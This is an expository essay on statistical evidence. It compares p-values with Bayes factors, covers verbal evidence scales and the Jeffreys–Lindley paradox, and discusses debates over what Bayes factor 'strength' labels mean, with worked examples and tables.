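Most published results come with a p-value instead of a Bayes factor, and textbooks attach verbal grades to p-values too. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from the null's prediction as the one observed. A fair coin gives at least eight heads or at least eight tails in 10.9% of ten-toss experiments, so eight heads in ten tosses has a p-value of 0.109. Sixteen heads in twenty has a p-value of 0.012. Both p-values are two-sided, meaning they include deviations in both directions, while a one-sided p-value includes only one.

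Unlike a Bayes factor, a p-value needs no rival hypothesis. Aust, Pawel and Wagenmakers (2026), in *Extracting Bayesian Evidence from Frequentist p-Values*, illustrate this with five heads in five tosses, which has a one-sided p-value of 0.031. If the rival hypothesis is a two-headed coin, the likelihood ratio is 32, which is strong evidence against a fair coin, but if it is a tosser whose technique gives heads about 51.5% of the time, the ratio is 1.17, which is almost no evidence.

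### The verbal scale for p-values

R. A. Fisher popularised the 5% and 1% levels in the 1920s, and textbook writers have since added verbal labels for the strength of evidence. Aust and colleagues compare the scales of Martin Bland and Larry Wasserman.

| p-value | Bland, 2015 | Wasserman, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.10 | little or no evidence | little or no evidence |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | weak | weak |
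| 0.01 to 0.05 | evidence | strong |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | strong | very strong |
| below 0.001 | very strong | very strong |

These grades measure evidence only against the null hypothesis. A p-value of 0.9 is graded "little or no evidence", however large the study, whereas a Bayes factor can favour the null.

Jeffreys' comparison of the 5% point with K = 10^(−1/2), and of the 1% point with K = 1/10, holds only for small samples. Under his large-sample formula for testing an even chance, the 5% point matches its K at about 7 observations and the 1% point at about 12. With 100 observations, a p-value of 0.05 gives a K of 1.2, which slightly favours the null.

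*Scales of Evidence for Model Selection: Fisher versus Jeffreys* (Efron and Gous, 2001, with a discussion by Datta and Lahiri) compares the two systems. The systems differ mainly in how they treat sample size. Fisher's grades depend only on how many standard errors separate the estimate from the null value, while Jeffreys' K also depends on the square root of the number of observations.

### A ceiling on the Bayes factor

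A p-value alone doesn't determine a Bayes factor, but it does limit how large one can reasonably be. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, gave a simple formula. For p below 1/e, or about 0.37, the Bayes factor against the null is at most

1 / (−e p ln p).

The formula can be derived in three steps:

- If the null is true, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1.
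- If the null is false, small p-values are more common. A simple family of densities with this property is ξp^(ξ−1), with ξ between 0 and 1. The Bayes factor is the value of this density at the observed p.
- The value of ξ that makes the Bayes factor largest is −1/ln p, and substituting it gives the formula.

The result is an upper bound because the last step uses the p-value to choose the alternative. The best ξ is 0.33 for p = 0.05 and 0.14 for p = 0.001. An alternative specified in advance would usually give weaker evidence against the null.

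| p-value | Highest Bayes factor | Jeffreys | Kass and Raftery | Lee and Wagenmakers | Lowest probability of the null, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2.5 | bare mention | bare mention | anecdotal | 29% |
| 0.01 | 8.0 | substantial | positive | moderate | 11% |
| 0.005 | 13.9 | strong | positive | strong | 6.7% |
| 0.001 | 53 | very strong | strong | very strong | 1.8% |

A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to at most the lowest class of evidence on each of these scales. On Lee and Wagenmakers' scale, evidence can be "moderate" only if p is below about 0.037, and "strong" only if p is below about 0.0075. *What's the evidence?* (Held, 2017) quotes a 2016 statement in which the American Statistical Association warned that a p-value of about 0.05 is "only weak evidence" against the null when considered alone.

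The formula assumes that the null is a precise value and that the p-value varies continuously. Coin tosses don't meet the second condition. Sixteen heads in twenty have a p-value of 0.012, which gives a ceiling of 7.0, below the Bayes factor of 10.3 calculated earlier. Statisticians often correct for this by counting only half the probability of the observed result. The p-value then falls to 0.0072 and the ceiling rises to 10.4.

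The bound also requires the alternative to be fairly spread out. If an alternative specifies a single effect size that happens to be correct, the evidence for it can exceed the bound. The documentation of *bcal*, an R function that calculates the bound, accordingly describes it as an approximation that covers "wide classes" of parameter priors.

### Berger and Sellke's result

The best-known comparison is an earlier one, in Berger and Sellke's *Testing a Point Null Hypothesis* (1987). They considered a normal mean with a known standard deviation, gave the null a probability of one half, and calculated how far the data could lower that probability. Instead of relying on one prior for the mean, they searched whole classes of priors for the one least favorable to the null. The next table gives their results as Bayes factors and adds a column for p = 0.005.

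| Parameter priors allowed | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 6.8 | 28 | 51 | 224 |
| Symmetric about the null | 3.4 | 14 | 26 | 113 |
| Symmetric, and never rising away from the null | 2.4 | 8.2 | 14 | 55 |
| Normal, centred on the null | 2.1 | 6.5 | 11 | 41 |

The third row nearly matches the formula of Sellke and colleagues. The first row is the generalised likelihood ratio, which puts all the weight on the value that fits the data best. Even this ratio is only 6.8 at p = 0.05, which leaves the null with a probability of 13%, compared with 29% under the third row. Berger and Sellke calculated that bringing the null down to 5% at p = 0.05 would require starting it at 15% and choosing the symmetric prior that most favours the alternative. In *Testing Precise Hypotheses*, Berger and Delampady (1987) found the same conflict for proportions.

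Berger and Sellke described a thought experiment for readers who distrust priors. An astronomer looks through old records of tests in which the truth later became known, and finds that half the null hypotheses were true. Among the tests whose results fell between 1.96 and 2 standard errors from the null, so that p was just under 0.05, at least 22% of the null hypotheses must have been true. This is consistent with only 5% of true nulls giving p-values below 0.05, because that rate is calculated over all tests of true nulls, not over the tests with p just under 0.05.

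They attributed the gap to the way a p-value is calculated, which replaces the observed result with the vaguer statement that the result was at least that extreme. Someone who started from even odds, was very unsure of the effect's size, and learned only that statement would give the null a probability of about p. The exact result is weaker evidence against the null, because it is the least extreme of the results the statement covers.

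Bayarri and colleagues calculated odds of 16 to 1 for a conventional study, but that figure is an average over all significant results. If the result is exactly p = 0.05, the likelihood ratio for the planned effect, in either direction, is only 2.4.

Berger and Sellke also proposed shifting the verbal labels by one standard error. They described a common rule of thumb in which an estimate one standard error from the null value is mild evidence against the null, two is significant, three is highly significant and four is overwhelming. Under their proposal, one standard error is no evidence, two is mild, three is significant and four is highly significant. They thought even this might overstate the evidence.

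### Why sample size prevents a fixed match

The ceilings show the most that a p-value could mean. What it does mean also depends on the sample size. Aust and colleagues revive an approximation that Jeffreys devised in the 1930s, which needs only a two-sided p-value and the effective sample size n. For the comparison of one group's mean with a fixed value, n is the number of observations. For two groups of equal size, it is half the number in each group. In their main version, the Bayes factor for the null is about

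√n × e^(−½ × W × (n − 1)/n),

where W is the squared number of standard errors between the estimate and the null value (3.84 when p = 0.05). The formula assumes a parameter prior that carries as much information as a single observation. The table gives the resulting Bayes factors against the null, with fractions where the data favour the null.

| Effective sample size | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.005 | p = 0.001 |
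|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.9 | 6.4 | 11 | 40 |
| 50 | 1/1.1 | 3.7 | 6.7 | 28 |
| 100 | 1/1.5 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 1/4.6 | 1/1.15 | 1.6 | 7.1 |
| 10,000 | 1/15 | 1/3.6 | 1/1.9 | 2.2 |

The verbal scales agree only in the first row, for two groups of 16 people, where a p-value of 0.005 is strong evidence on both kinds of scale. Aust and colleagues call this a "cherry-picked point of comparison", because at that sample size the Bayes factor is close to its maximum for normal priors.

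A given p-value is weaker evidence against the null in a larger sample because it corresponds to a smaller estimated effect. With 8 observations, p = 0.01 means an estimate 0.91 standard deviations from the null value, roughly the size of effect expected under the alternative. With 10,000 observations, the estimate is only 0.026 standard deviations away. The alternative assigns very little probability to effects that small, so the data are more probable under the null. For any fixed p-value, the Bayes factor eventually favours the null as the sample grows, which statisticians call the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

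P-values and Bayes factors can support opposite conclusions from the same data. *Do P-Values Exaggerate the Evidence?* (Mayo, 2018) describes a particle physics test of whether exactly 20% of collisions are of a certain type. Of 527,135 collisions, 106,298 (20.165%) were. The p-value is 0.0027, which is strong evidence against 20% on Bland's scale and very strong evidence on Wasserman's. With a uniform prior on the proportion, the Bayes factor is 8.1 in favour of 20%, which is moderate evidence on Lee and Wagenmakers' scale.

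The approximation works well on real data. Aust and colleagues compared it with a standard Bayes factor for 704 published t-tests, and it was off by more than a factor of 3 only in very small samples. The p-values corresponded less closely to the Bayes factors, because for the same p-value large samples gave weaker evidence than small ones. In 39 published comparisons of two proportions, the p-values had no clear relationship with the Bayes factors, while the approximation remained close.

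For mental arithmetic, the Bayes factor for the null is roughly 3p√n when p is below 0.10. With p = 0.005 and n = 100, this gives a Bayes factor of 6.7 against the null, compared with 4.9 from the fuller formula. The rule implies that p must shrink in proportion to 1/√n for the evidence to stay the same. By the fuller formula, a Bayes factor of 10 against the null requires a p-value of about 0.0023 with 100 observations and about 0.0002 with 10,000.

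The interpretation of large p-values also depends on sample size. The Bayes factor for the null has a maximum of √n, so a study with 9 observations can support the null by at most 3 to 1, and one with 900 by up to 30 to 1. A p-value above 0.10 in a large study may therefore be moderate or strong evidence of no effect, although it counts as little or no evidence on both textbook scales.

### What happens to significant clinical trials

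*Generalized Jeffreys's Approximate Objective Bayes Factor* (Velidi, Kalaria and colleagues, 2025) extended the formula to tests of several parameters at once and applied it to 71,126 results from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry of clinical trials. Of these, 30,790 were significant at the 0.05 level. For 35.5% of the significant results, the evidence against the null was anecdotal at best, and for 4,088 (13%) the Bayes factor favoured the null. Velidi and colleagues counted 487 cases of the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox.

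They interpret the 4,088 contradictory results as probable false alarms, mainly because the share of all findings that were significant at a given level but favoured the null was close to that level. The data don't fully support this. If every null hypothesis in the collection were true, chance would produce about 3,560 significant results at the 0.05 level, fewer than the 4,088 they list. And 43% of the results were significant, which means many of the null hypotheses must be false. Selective reporting and p-values recorded as exactly 0.05 probably account for part of the excess, but some of the contradictory results are probably real but small effects in large trials.

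### The proposal to use 0.005

In 2017 Daniel Benjamin and dozens of co-authors proposed, in *Redefine Statistical Significance*, lowering the p-value threshold for claims of new discoveries from 0.05 to 0.005. They argued, as the tables above show, that a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a Bayes factor against the null of at most about 2.5 to 3.4 for most reasonable alternatives, while 0.005 corresponds to at most 14 to 26, which is strong evidence on Jeffreys's scale. Keeping 80% power at the stricter threshold takes about 70% more observations.

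The argument supports the claim that 0.05 is too lenient more strongly than the claim that 0.005 is strict enough. The evidence at p = 0.005 can be well below the ceiling of 14, since the approximate Bayes factor is 4.9 with 100 observations and 1.6 with 1,000. Navarro and Foxcroft, in a statistics textbook, would call anything from 3 to 20 "weak" or "modest" at best, so by their standard even 14 is modest at best. Good had suggested a threshold that falls as the sample grows, which fits the Bayes factor better than any fixed number.

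### The error-statistical reply

Many statisticians summarise these results by saying that p-values overstate the evidence. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, objects that this charge assumes a Bayes factor or posterior probability is the right measure of evidence. In the error-statistical tradition that Mayo defends, data support a claim only if the claim has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. A p-value helps to assess the test and was never meant as the probability of the null. Error Statistics' *(JAN #2) Leisurely cruise January 2026* (2026) restates that quantities that measure different things need not be equal. Mayo borrows an analogy from the statistician Stephen Senn, who compares the critics to a police force that replaces a minimum height of 6 feet with a minimum weight of 6 stone (38 kg) because the old number was 6.

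Senn adds that Bayesians disagree among themselves by as much as they disagree with p-values. Suppose two scientists testing a drug agree on how likely it is to help and by how much. They differ only about what happens if it doesn't help. One thinks it might do harm, and the other thinks it would do nothing. After a trial gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05, the first scientist puts the probability that the drug has no benefit at 1/20, and the second puts it at 19/20.

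The first scientist's answer equals the p-value for a reason. George Casella and Roger Berger argued in 1987 that the conflict comes from concentrating half the prior probability on a single point. If the question is only whether an effect is positive or negative, and the prior is spread smoothly, the one-sided p-value is roughly the probability that the direction is wrong. For the coin, eight heads in ten have a one-sided p-value of 0.033 when the exact result counts half. This gives odds of 29.6 to 1, the same as the Bayes factor for "favours heads" against "favours tails". Andrew Gelman objects that this interpretation is too generous, because an estimate one standard error from zero, which chance often produces, would justify odds of 5 to 1 on its direction.

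Mayo objects in turn that Berger and Sellke's method finds evidence for the null too easily. Suppose a water plant should discharge water at 150 degrees, and 100 readings have a mean of 152 with a standard error of 1. The p-value is 0.05, but their Jeffreys-type prior raises the probability of exactly 150 from 50% to 60%. If the true temperature were 151, the mean would fall below 152 in 84% of samples, and each of those would also raise the probability of 150. But a rise from 50% to 60% is a Bayes factor of only 1.5, worth no more than a "bare mention" on Jeffreys' scale, which makes the example less damaging. A significance test would also miss a difference of one degree 84% of the time, though it would not count the miss as evidence for 150.

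Mayo's objection succeeds against anyone who treats the mismatch as proof that p-values are miscalculated Bayes factors. Berger and Sellke answer that people run tests to find out whether hypotheses are true, and that most non-specialists read a p-value of 0.05 as meaning that the null is very likely wrong. Mayo doesn't defend that reading either, and holds that a small p-value may show only that it is worth collecting more data. The objection therefore defends significance testing but gives little support to textbook scales on which a p-value of 0.03 counts as "strong evidence".

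Both sides also agree that interpreting a p-value requires taking the sample size into account. A Bayesian includes it in the Bayes factor. Mayo leaves the p-value unchanged and uses the sample size to judge how large a discrepancy the data indicate. In the physics example, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 20.06% to 20.27%, so the test is good evidence that the proportion is not exactly 20% and equally good evidence that it is very close to 20%.

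## Whether equal Bayes factors mean equal strength

A p-value of 0.01 is stronger evidence in a small study than in a large one. Anyone who grades Bayes factors on a fixed scale assumes they don't have this problem, so that a Bayes factor of 10 is equally strong evidence in a drug trial, a particle search and a comparison of cosmological models. A simple check is to change the parameter prior while keeping the data fixed.

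### One result, four grades

Suppose a trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure by 3 mmHg, with a standard error of 1. The null hypothesis is that the drug does nothing. Under the alternative, the true effect comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, and the variance of that distribution expresses how large the effect might plausibly be. Let z be the number of standard errors between the estimate and the null value, here 3, and let n be the prior variance divided by the squared standard error. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, gives the Bayes factor for the null in this situation. Its inverse, the Bayes factor against the null, is

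e^(nz² / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1).

| Prior variance, in squared standard errors (n) | Standard deviation of the prior | Bayes factor against the null | Jeffreys' grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 mmHg | 18 | strong |
| 100 | 10 mmHg | 8.6 | substantial |
| 1,000 | 32 mmHg | 2.8 | bare mention |
| 10,000 | 100 mmHg | 0.9 | null supported |

Every row uses the same data. A doctor would dismiss the last two priors, which allow for effects far larger than ordinary blood-pressure tablets produce. But the first two are both defensible, and they put the trial in different grades.

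The formula shows why. When the prior is wide, the exponential is close to e^(z²/2), or 90, which is the likelihood ratio for the best-fitting effect and does not depend on the prior. The square root is then close to the width of the prior in standard errors, so

Bayes factor against the null ≈ 90 × standard error / standard deviation of the prior.

Cousins (2013), in *The Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox and Discovery Criteria in High Energy Physics*, calls the last ratio the Ockham factor because it penalises an alternative for being vague. An alternative that spreads its probability over effects of up to 200 mmHg in either direction assigns very little probability to effects near 3 mmHg. Making a wide prior ten times wider divides the Bayes factor by ten, a drop of two of Jeffreys' grades.

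More data do not remove this dependence on the prior, which Cousins notes can surprise people who use Bayesian methods mainly for estimation. The four priors change the Bayes factor 20-fold but hardly change the estimated effect, which is 2.7 mmHg with the narrowest prior and 3.0 with the others.

No normal prior centred on zero can raise the Bayes factor for this trial above 18.2, but a wide enough one can bring it as close to zero as one likes. A carelessly wide prior therefore cannot exaggerate the evidence for an effect, but it can make the data appear to support the null. Robert finds this reasonable, because someone completely undecided about the size of the effect has not described an alternative worth choosing.

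Many researchers use their software's default width. A common choice for comparing two groups is a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, whose scale sets how large an effect to expect in standard deviations. *The Bayes Factor Reversal Paradox* (2025) quotes Robert's objection that the Cauchy scale "has no particular reason to be set to 1". Later advice was to set it to about 0.71. For a small observed effect in a large sample, the Bayes factor for the null is proportional to the scale, so lowering it from 1 to 0.71 turns a Bayes factor of 4 into 2.8, or "moderate" into "anecdotal" on Lee and Wagenmakers' scale. The 2025 paper also proves that, in the model it studies, changing the scale can reverse the conclusion, as in the last row of the table.

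### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

The table also shows the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox, in which the same p-value comes to favour the null as the sample grows. The quantity n rises when the prior gets wider or when more data shrink the standard error. If the prior variance equals the variance of a single observation, n is the sample size, and the rows are studies of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 people that all have a p-value of 0.0027.

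Dennis Lindley, who made the paradox famous in 1957, described a case in which a frequentist could be 95% confident that an effect existed while a Bayesian was 95% sure that it did not. Robert calculates that this happens with z = 1.96 and 16,818 observations if the two hypotheses start out equally probable. If the null starts out ten times as probable as the alternative, 164 observations are enough.

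Lindley used a uniform prior but left the length of the interval it covered out of the Bayes factor, and another statistician, M. S. Bartlett, pointed out within the year that it should be included. A small sample with a very wide prior therefore produces the paradox just as well as a large sample does, because only the ratio of the prior's width to the standard error matters.

Robert stresses that z does not stay fixed as a real study grows. If the true effect is 0.3 standard deviations, 100 observations give a z of about 3 and a Bayes factor of 8.6 against the null. With 400 observations, z is about 6 and the Bayes factor is about 3 million. The paradox arises only between studies of different sizes that happen to have the same z, so it does not mean that collecting more data misleads a Bayesian.

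Jeffreys knew that his tests and p-values diverged in large samples, but he expected serious disagreement to be rare and thought it might mean that the observations were correlated. Cousins argues that the disagreement arises only when the null hypothesis covers a range much narrower than the standard error, and the standard error is much narrower than the prior. Many statisticians doubt that the first condition ever holds, because they think no effect is exactly zero. Cousins quotes one, Kadane, who had looked for about 15 years for a null hypothesis he could seriously believe and had found only one, in a test of an astrologer. Physicists do believe some null hypotheses, such as that the photon has no mass.

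Particle physicists usually claim a discovery at five standard errors. To cancel a result of that size, the prior would have to be about 270,000 times as wide as the standard error, compared with about 3,000 times for a result of four standard errors and 90 times for three. Cousins finds particle experiments in which the prior is wide enough, relative to the standard error, to overturn a result of four standard errors. The same Bayes factor can therefore come from a modest excess with a narrow prior or a much larger excess with a very wide prior.

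*Objective Bayesian approach to the Jeffreys-Lindley paradox* (2020) proposes priors that express complete indifference to the sample size. With these priors, the Bayes factor no longer depends on the sample size and the paradox disappears. This solves the problem only for researchers willing to adopt such priors.

### A test on simulated curves

In *Is the Jeffreys' scale a reliable tool for Bayesian model comparison*, the cosmologists Savvas Nesseris and Juan García-Bellido tested the scale on simulated data. They generated 31 noisy points along a smooth curve that rises to a peak and then falls, fitted polynomials with different numbers of parameters, and calculated the Bayes factors between the polynomials.

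Nesseris and García-Bellido expected a polynomial with 14 parameters to lose heavily to one with 4. With flat priors three standard errors wide, the Bayes factor favoured the simpler polynomial by only 3.3 to 1 (a natural logarithm of 1.2). With priors seven standard errors wide, the Bayes factor between polynomials with 4 and 10 parameters was exactly 1. In data simulated from a parabola, which has three parameters, the Bayes factor favoured a polynomial with 4 parameters over one with 12 by only about 3 to 1. When they compared the true curve with polynomials of about ten parameters, the scale rated the evidence against the true curve as strong.

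They tested Kass and Raftery's cut-offs of 3, 20 and 150, not the scale Jeffreys published. They wrote that they were criticising only the thresholds, not the Bayes factor, and considered the thresholds as arbitrary as the usual 68% and 95% confidence limits. They concluded that using the same thresholds for every model and data set can bias the conclusions.

Their results only partly support this diagnosis. A Bayes factor of 1 favours neither model on any scale, so moving the cut-offs would not have ruled out the polynomial with 10 parameters. The priors are a likelier cause. In the calculations with flat priors, Nesseris and García-Bellido centred each prior on the best-fitting value and made its width a multiple of the fitted error, so every extra parameter was already tuned to the data. For a single parameter, such a prior reduces a model's marginal likelihood by a factor of 1.4 if it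 is three standard errors wide and 2.8 if it is seven, so useless parameters carry little penalty.

The same choice could explain the evidence against the true curve. Turing's limit on misleading evidence applies only if the researcher fixes the priors before seeing the data. Nesseris and García-Bellido also based their conclusions about each curve on a single simulated data set, and Bayes factors vary a lot from one data set to the next.

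### How much a repeat would change the answer

*Using evidence to make decisions*, by Charles Jenkins, measures that variation using the example of a spectral line, a peak in the light from a source at a particular wavelength. The task is to decide whether the peak is Gaussian or Lorentzian, a shape with heavier tails. The signal at the peak was only ten times the noise, and the two best-fitting curves looked almost the same, but the Bayes factor favoured the Lorentzian by 335 to 1.

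Surprised by this, Jenkins simulated the observation 1,000 times. The Bayes factors covered every class of the scale, from "not worth more than a bare mention" to "decisive". The average weight of evidence corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, a tenth of the first result.

Turing found a rule for this variation during the war. If the weight of evidence for a true hypothesis follows a normal distribution, its variance is twice its mean in natural units. In Jenkins's example the mean is 3.5, the natural logarithm of 33, so the variance is 7 and the standard deviation is 2.6. If the line is Lorentzian, the rule gives the following shares of repeated experiments.

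| Jeffreys' grade | Share of repeats |
|---|---|
| evidence favours the wrong shape | 9% |
| bare mention | 9% |
| substantial | 14% |
| strong | 17% |
| very strong | 17% |
| decisive | 34% |

Jenkins finds that a researcher who insists on decisive evidence will identify a Lorentzian line less than 40% of the time. Jenkins concludes that a decisive value may be an outlier that leads to the wrong decision.

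Variation between repeats does not make an observed Bayes factor weaker evidence. Turing also found that if the hypothesis is false, the weight of evidence has the same spread as when it is true, but a mean of −3.5. At any weight w, the height of the bell curve for a true hypothesis divided by the height of the curve for a false one is e^w, which is the Bayes factor. A Bayes factor of 335 therefore turns up 335 times as often when the line is Lorentzian as when it is Gaussian, however noisy the experiment. If the line were Gaussian, a decisive result for the Lorentzian would appear in only about one repeat in 900. The variation does matter when researchers plan a study or try to replicate one, because it shows how far a repeat might differ.

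Egidi and Ntzoufras (2026), in *Stochastic Bayes factors*, think researchers should report the variation anyway. They regard the usual scale as subjective and object that a single Bayes factor hides the randomness of the data. Their method has four steps:

- Fit one of the two models and draw parameter values from its posterior distribution.
- Use each draw to simulate a new data set as large as the original.
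- Calculate the Bayes factor for every simulated data set.
- Repeat the process with the other model, and compare both sets of Bayes factors with the observed one.

In the blood-pressure trial with a prior standard deviation of 10 mmHg, the observed Bayes factor was 8.6. When repeats of the trial are simulated from the fitted alternative, roughly two thirds of the Bayes factors fall between about 1/3 and 1,300. A replication may therefore fall in a different class. Egidi and Ntzoufras also prove that if researchers simulate from the prior instead of the posterior, the average Bayes factor favors the true model in large samples only when that model is in the numerator.

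### When both hypotheses are wrong

The defence of the single Bayes factor assumes that one of the two hypotheses is true. Often neither is, as when Nesseris and García-Bellido compared two polynomials. Dennis, Ponciano and colleagues (2019), in *Errors in Statistical Inference Under Model Misspecification*, analyse the likelihood ratio between two fully specified models when neither is true. They define a model's distance from the truth as the average amount, per observation, by which the true model's log likelihood exceeds that model's. After n observations, the log likelihood ratio has a mean of n times the difference between the two distances, and a standard deviation that grows with √n. The evidence therefore builds up for whichever model is closer to the truth.

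Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and someone compares the hypothesis that it is fair with the hypothesis that it lands heads 80% of the time. If 1,000 tosses give 600 heads, the likelihood ratio favours the fair coin by more than 10³⁶ to 1, far beyond the threshold for "decisive" on any scale. Yet a fair coin would give a result at least that uneven only about once in four billion sets of 1,000 tosses. The comparison correctly shows that 50% is closer to the truth than 80%, but the label "decisive" could lead a reader to conclude that the coin is fair.

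The problem is worse when the two models are equally wrong. Suppose the coin is fair and the hypotheses are 40% and 60% heads. The log likelihood ratio averages zero, but its spread grows with the number of tosses, so large ratios appear by chance. With 510 heads in 1,000 tosses, the ratio is 3,300 to 1 in favour of 60%. About 73% of 1,000-toss experiments give decisive evidence for one of the two false hypotheses, with chance determining which. Turing's limit does not prevent this because it applies only when one of the hypotheses is true.

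Dennis and colleagues still prefer the likelihood ratio to a conventional test in these conditions. The chance that the ratio favours the better model rises with the sample size, while a test's error rate can rise towards 100%. But they defend the ratio as a way to choose the better of two models, and most readers take "decisive evidence" to mean more than that.

Amendola, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *The distribution of Bayes' factor*, treat the Bayes factor as a test statistic. They work out how it would vary if each model were true and check whether the observed value would be surprising, so the result may be compatible with one model, both or neither. *On The Distribution of Bayesian Evidences* (2021) similarly attaches a p-value to the Bayes factor for data sets that cosmologists commonly use. Amendola and colleagues use probability thresholds instead of the Jeffreys scale, which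 they call arbitrary. When the prior is very wide, their method also removes the influence of its width, because the width then adds the same constant to the logarithm of the observed Bayes factor and every simulated one.

The drawback is that the measure of evidence becomes a p-value again. In the blood-pressure example, the Bayes factor rises as z moves away from zero, so ranking the observed Bayes factor among simulated ones is the same as ranking z by its distance from zero. If the null is true, a result at least this extreme has a probability of 0.0027 in all four rows. The four rows now agree, but readers who turned to Bayes factors to avoid the problems of p-values face those problems again.

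### Whether the number has a fixed meaning

In *How to Measure Statistical Evidence and Its Strength*, Al-Labadi, Alzaatreh and Evans (2023) argue that there is no universal scale on which equal Bayes factors from different problems always mean equal strength. They cite the Jeffreys–Lindley paradox and give the example of a criminal who leaves evidence of a trait that 1,000 people in the population share. The police pick someone at random who turns out to have the trait. The Bayes factor for guilt is about 100 if the population is 100,000 and about 1,001 if it is a million. Both are decisive on Jeffreys' scale, but the probability of guilt is only 1 in 1,000 in either case, because each of the 1,000 people with the trait is equally likely to be the criminal.

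They propose reporting two numbers instead of one, a relative belief ratio and its strength. The relative belief ratio is the posterior probability of a hypothesis divided by its prior probability, or the ratio of the two densities for a value on a continuous scale. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the hypothesis and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, but the size of the ratio does not measure the strength of that evidence. For a single parameter value, the strength is the posterior probability that the true value has a relative belief ratio no higher than that of the hypothesised value. A ratio below 1 with a strength near 0 is strong evidence against the hypothesis. A ratio above 1 is strong evidence for it only if the strength is near 1.

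In the blood-pressure trial, effects of 0 and 6 mmHg are equally far from the estimate of 3. The strength is therefore the posterior probability that the true effect is below 0 or above 6.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Relative belief ratio for no effect | Strength | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 mmHg | 0.06 | 0.0024 | strong evidence against |
| 10 mmHg | 0.12 | 0.0026 | strong evidence against |
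| 32 mmHg | 0.35 | 0.0027 | strong evidence against |
| 100 mmHg | 1.11 | 0.0027 | weak evidence for |

The strength barely changes with the prior, which is an improvement. But it is almost identical to the p-value here, and the direction of the evidence still flips in the last row. Al-Labadi and colleagues do not replace Jeffreys' cut-offs with new ones. They think the posterior probability required depends on what it is used for. A probability of 1 in 1,000 is far too low to convict anybody, but it might justify keeping a possible carrier of a dangerous infection at home for a few days.

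Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2015), in *The philosophy of Bayes factors and the quantification of statistical evidence*, take the opposite position. They define evidence as the effect that data should have on belief. Evidence is always relative, because data support one hypothesis only in comparison with another. The Bayes factor measures that effect directly, since it multiplies everyone's prior odds by the same number.

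They also accept that the answer depends on the parameter prior. In their example, two research teams test whether men and women have equal working memory. With 40 men and 40 women, the women score 0.2 standard deviations higher. One team uses a Cauchy prior with a scale of 0.71 for its alternative and gets a Bayes factor of 3.04 in favour of no difference. The other team expects any difference to be moderate, so it uses a prior with two humps and gets 4.02. On Jeffreys' scale, the first result is worth only a bare mention and the second is substantial.

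Morey and colleagues see nothing wrong with this, because the teams asked slightly different questions. A hypothesis such as "the mean is not 100" predicts nothing without a parameter prior. On this view, each of the four rows of the blood-pressure table corresponds to a different question. The alternative with a standard deviation of 100 mmHg predicted huge effects, but the observed effect was small, so the null predicted the result slightly better. That Bayes factor is correct, but nobody had proposed that alternative. Morey and colleagues warn that automatic use of Bayes factors produces comparisons between hypotheses that interest no one.

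This argument is a good defence of the Bayes factor but does not justify a fixed set of labels. To judge a result labelled "strong", a reader needs to know which alternative the researchers chose and whether either hypothesis describes the data well.

The two sides agree on the arithmetic and on the direction of the evidence when the Bayes factor is above or below 1, but they disagree about what "strength" means. Morey and colleagues define it as the size of the change in the odds, so equal Bayes factors are equally strong. Al-Labadi and colleagues define it as how firmly a person should believe the conclusion afterwards, which also depends on the prior odds. In the crime example, Morey and colleagues would call the evidence from the larger population ten times stronger, and say that it had to rule out ten times as many innocent people. Al-Labadi and colleagues would call the evidence very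 weak in both cases.

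## Reading a strength label as a probability

Morey and Al-Labadi disagree about what "strength" should mean, but the published scales all grade the Bayes factor, which measures how much the data change the odds. Many readers, and some authors, think the label describes the resulting odds. They take "decisive evidence" for a hypothesis to mean that it is almost certainly true, which follows only if it was fairly probable beforehand.

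The next table shows where evidence lying exactly on each of Jeffreys' upper four cut-offs leaves a hypothesis, from four starting points.

| Prior probability | 3.2 (substantial begins) | 10 (strong begins) | 32 (very strong begins) | 100 (decisive begins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% | 91% | 97% | 99% |
| 10% | 26% | 53% | 78% | 92% |
| 1% | 3.1% | 9.2% | 24% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 9.1% |

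Only the top row fits the usual reading of the labels. Decisive evidence leaves a hypothesis that starts at 1% probability about as likely to be true as false, and one that starts at 0.1% probably false. Strong evidence for a hypothesis that starts at 10% leads to nearly the same probability as decisive evidence for one that starts at 1%, because the tenfold difference in the evidence roughly cancels the difference in the starting odds.

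*Preventing common misconceptions about Bayes Factors* (Lakens, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99.9% certain that telepathy does not exist and might be 98% certain after reading an impressive study. The odds against telepathy have fallen from 999:1 to 49:1, so the study supplied a Bayes factor of about 20. That is strong evidence on most scales, but the reader is still nearly sure that telepathy does not exist.

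The distinction matters in practice because some journals set a minimum Bayes factor. According to Lakens, *Nature Human Behaviour* asks researchers who use Bayes factors in registered reports, which a journal accepts before the data are collected, to guarantee that they will keep collecting data until the factor is at least 10 in favor of either hypothesis. A factor of 10 is strong evidence, but it raises the probability of a hypothesis that started at 10% only to 53%.

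### High probability from weak evidence

Readers can also make the reverse mistake of inferring from a high posterior probability that the study behind it provided strong evidence. If a paper reports that a hypothesis now has a 95% probability, the posterior odds are 19 to 1. Dividing those odds by the prior odds, as the geneticists did, gives the study's Bayes factor.

| Prior probability | Bayes factor needed to reach 95% | Lee and Wagenmakers' label |
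|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1/5.2 | moderate, against the hypothesis |
| 90% | 2.1 | anecdotal |
| 50% | 19 | strong |
| 10% | 171 | extreme |
| 1% | 1,881 | extreme |
| 0.1% | 18,981 | extreme |

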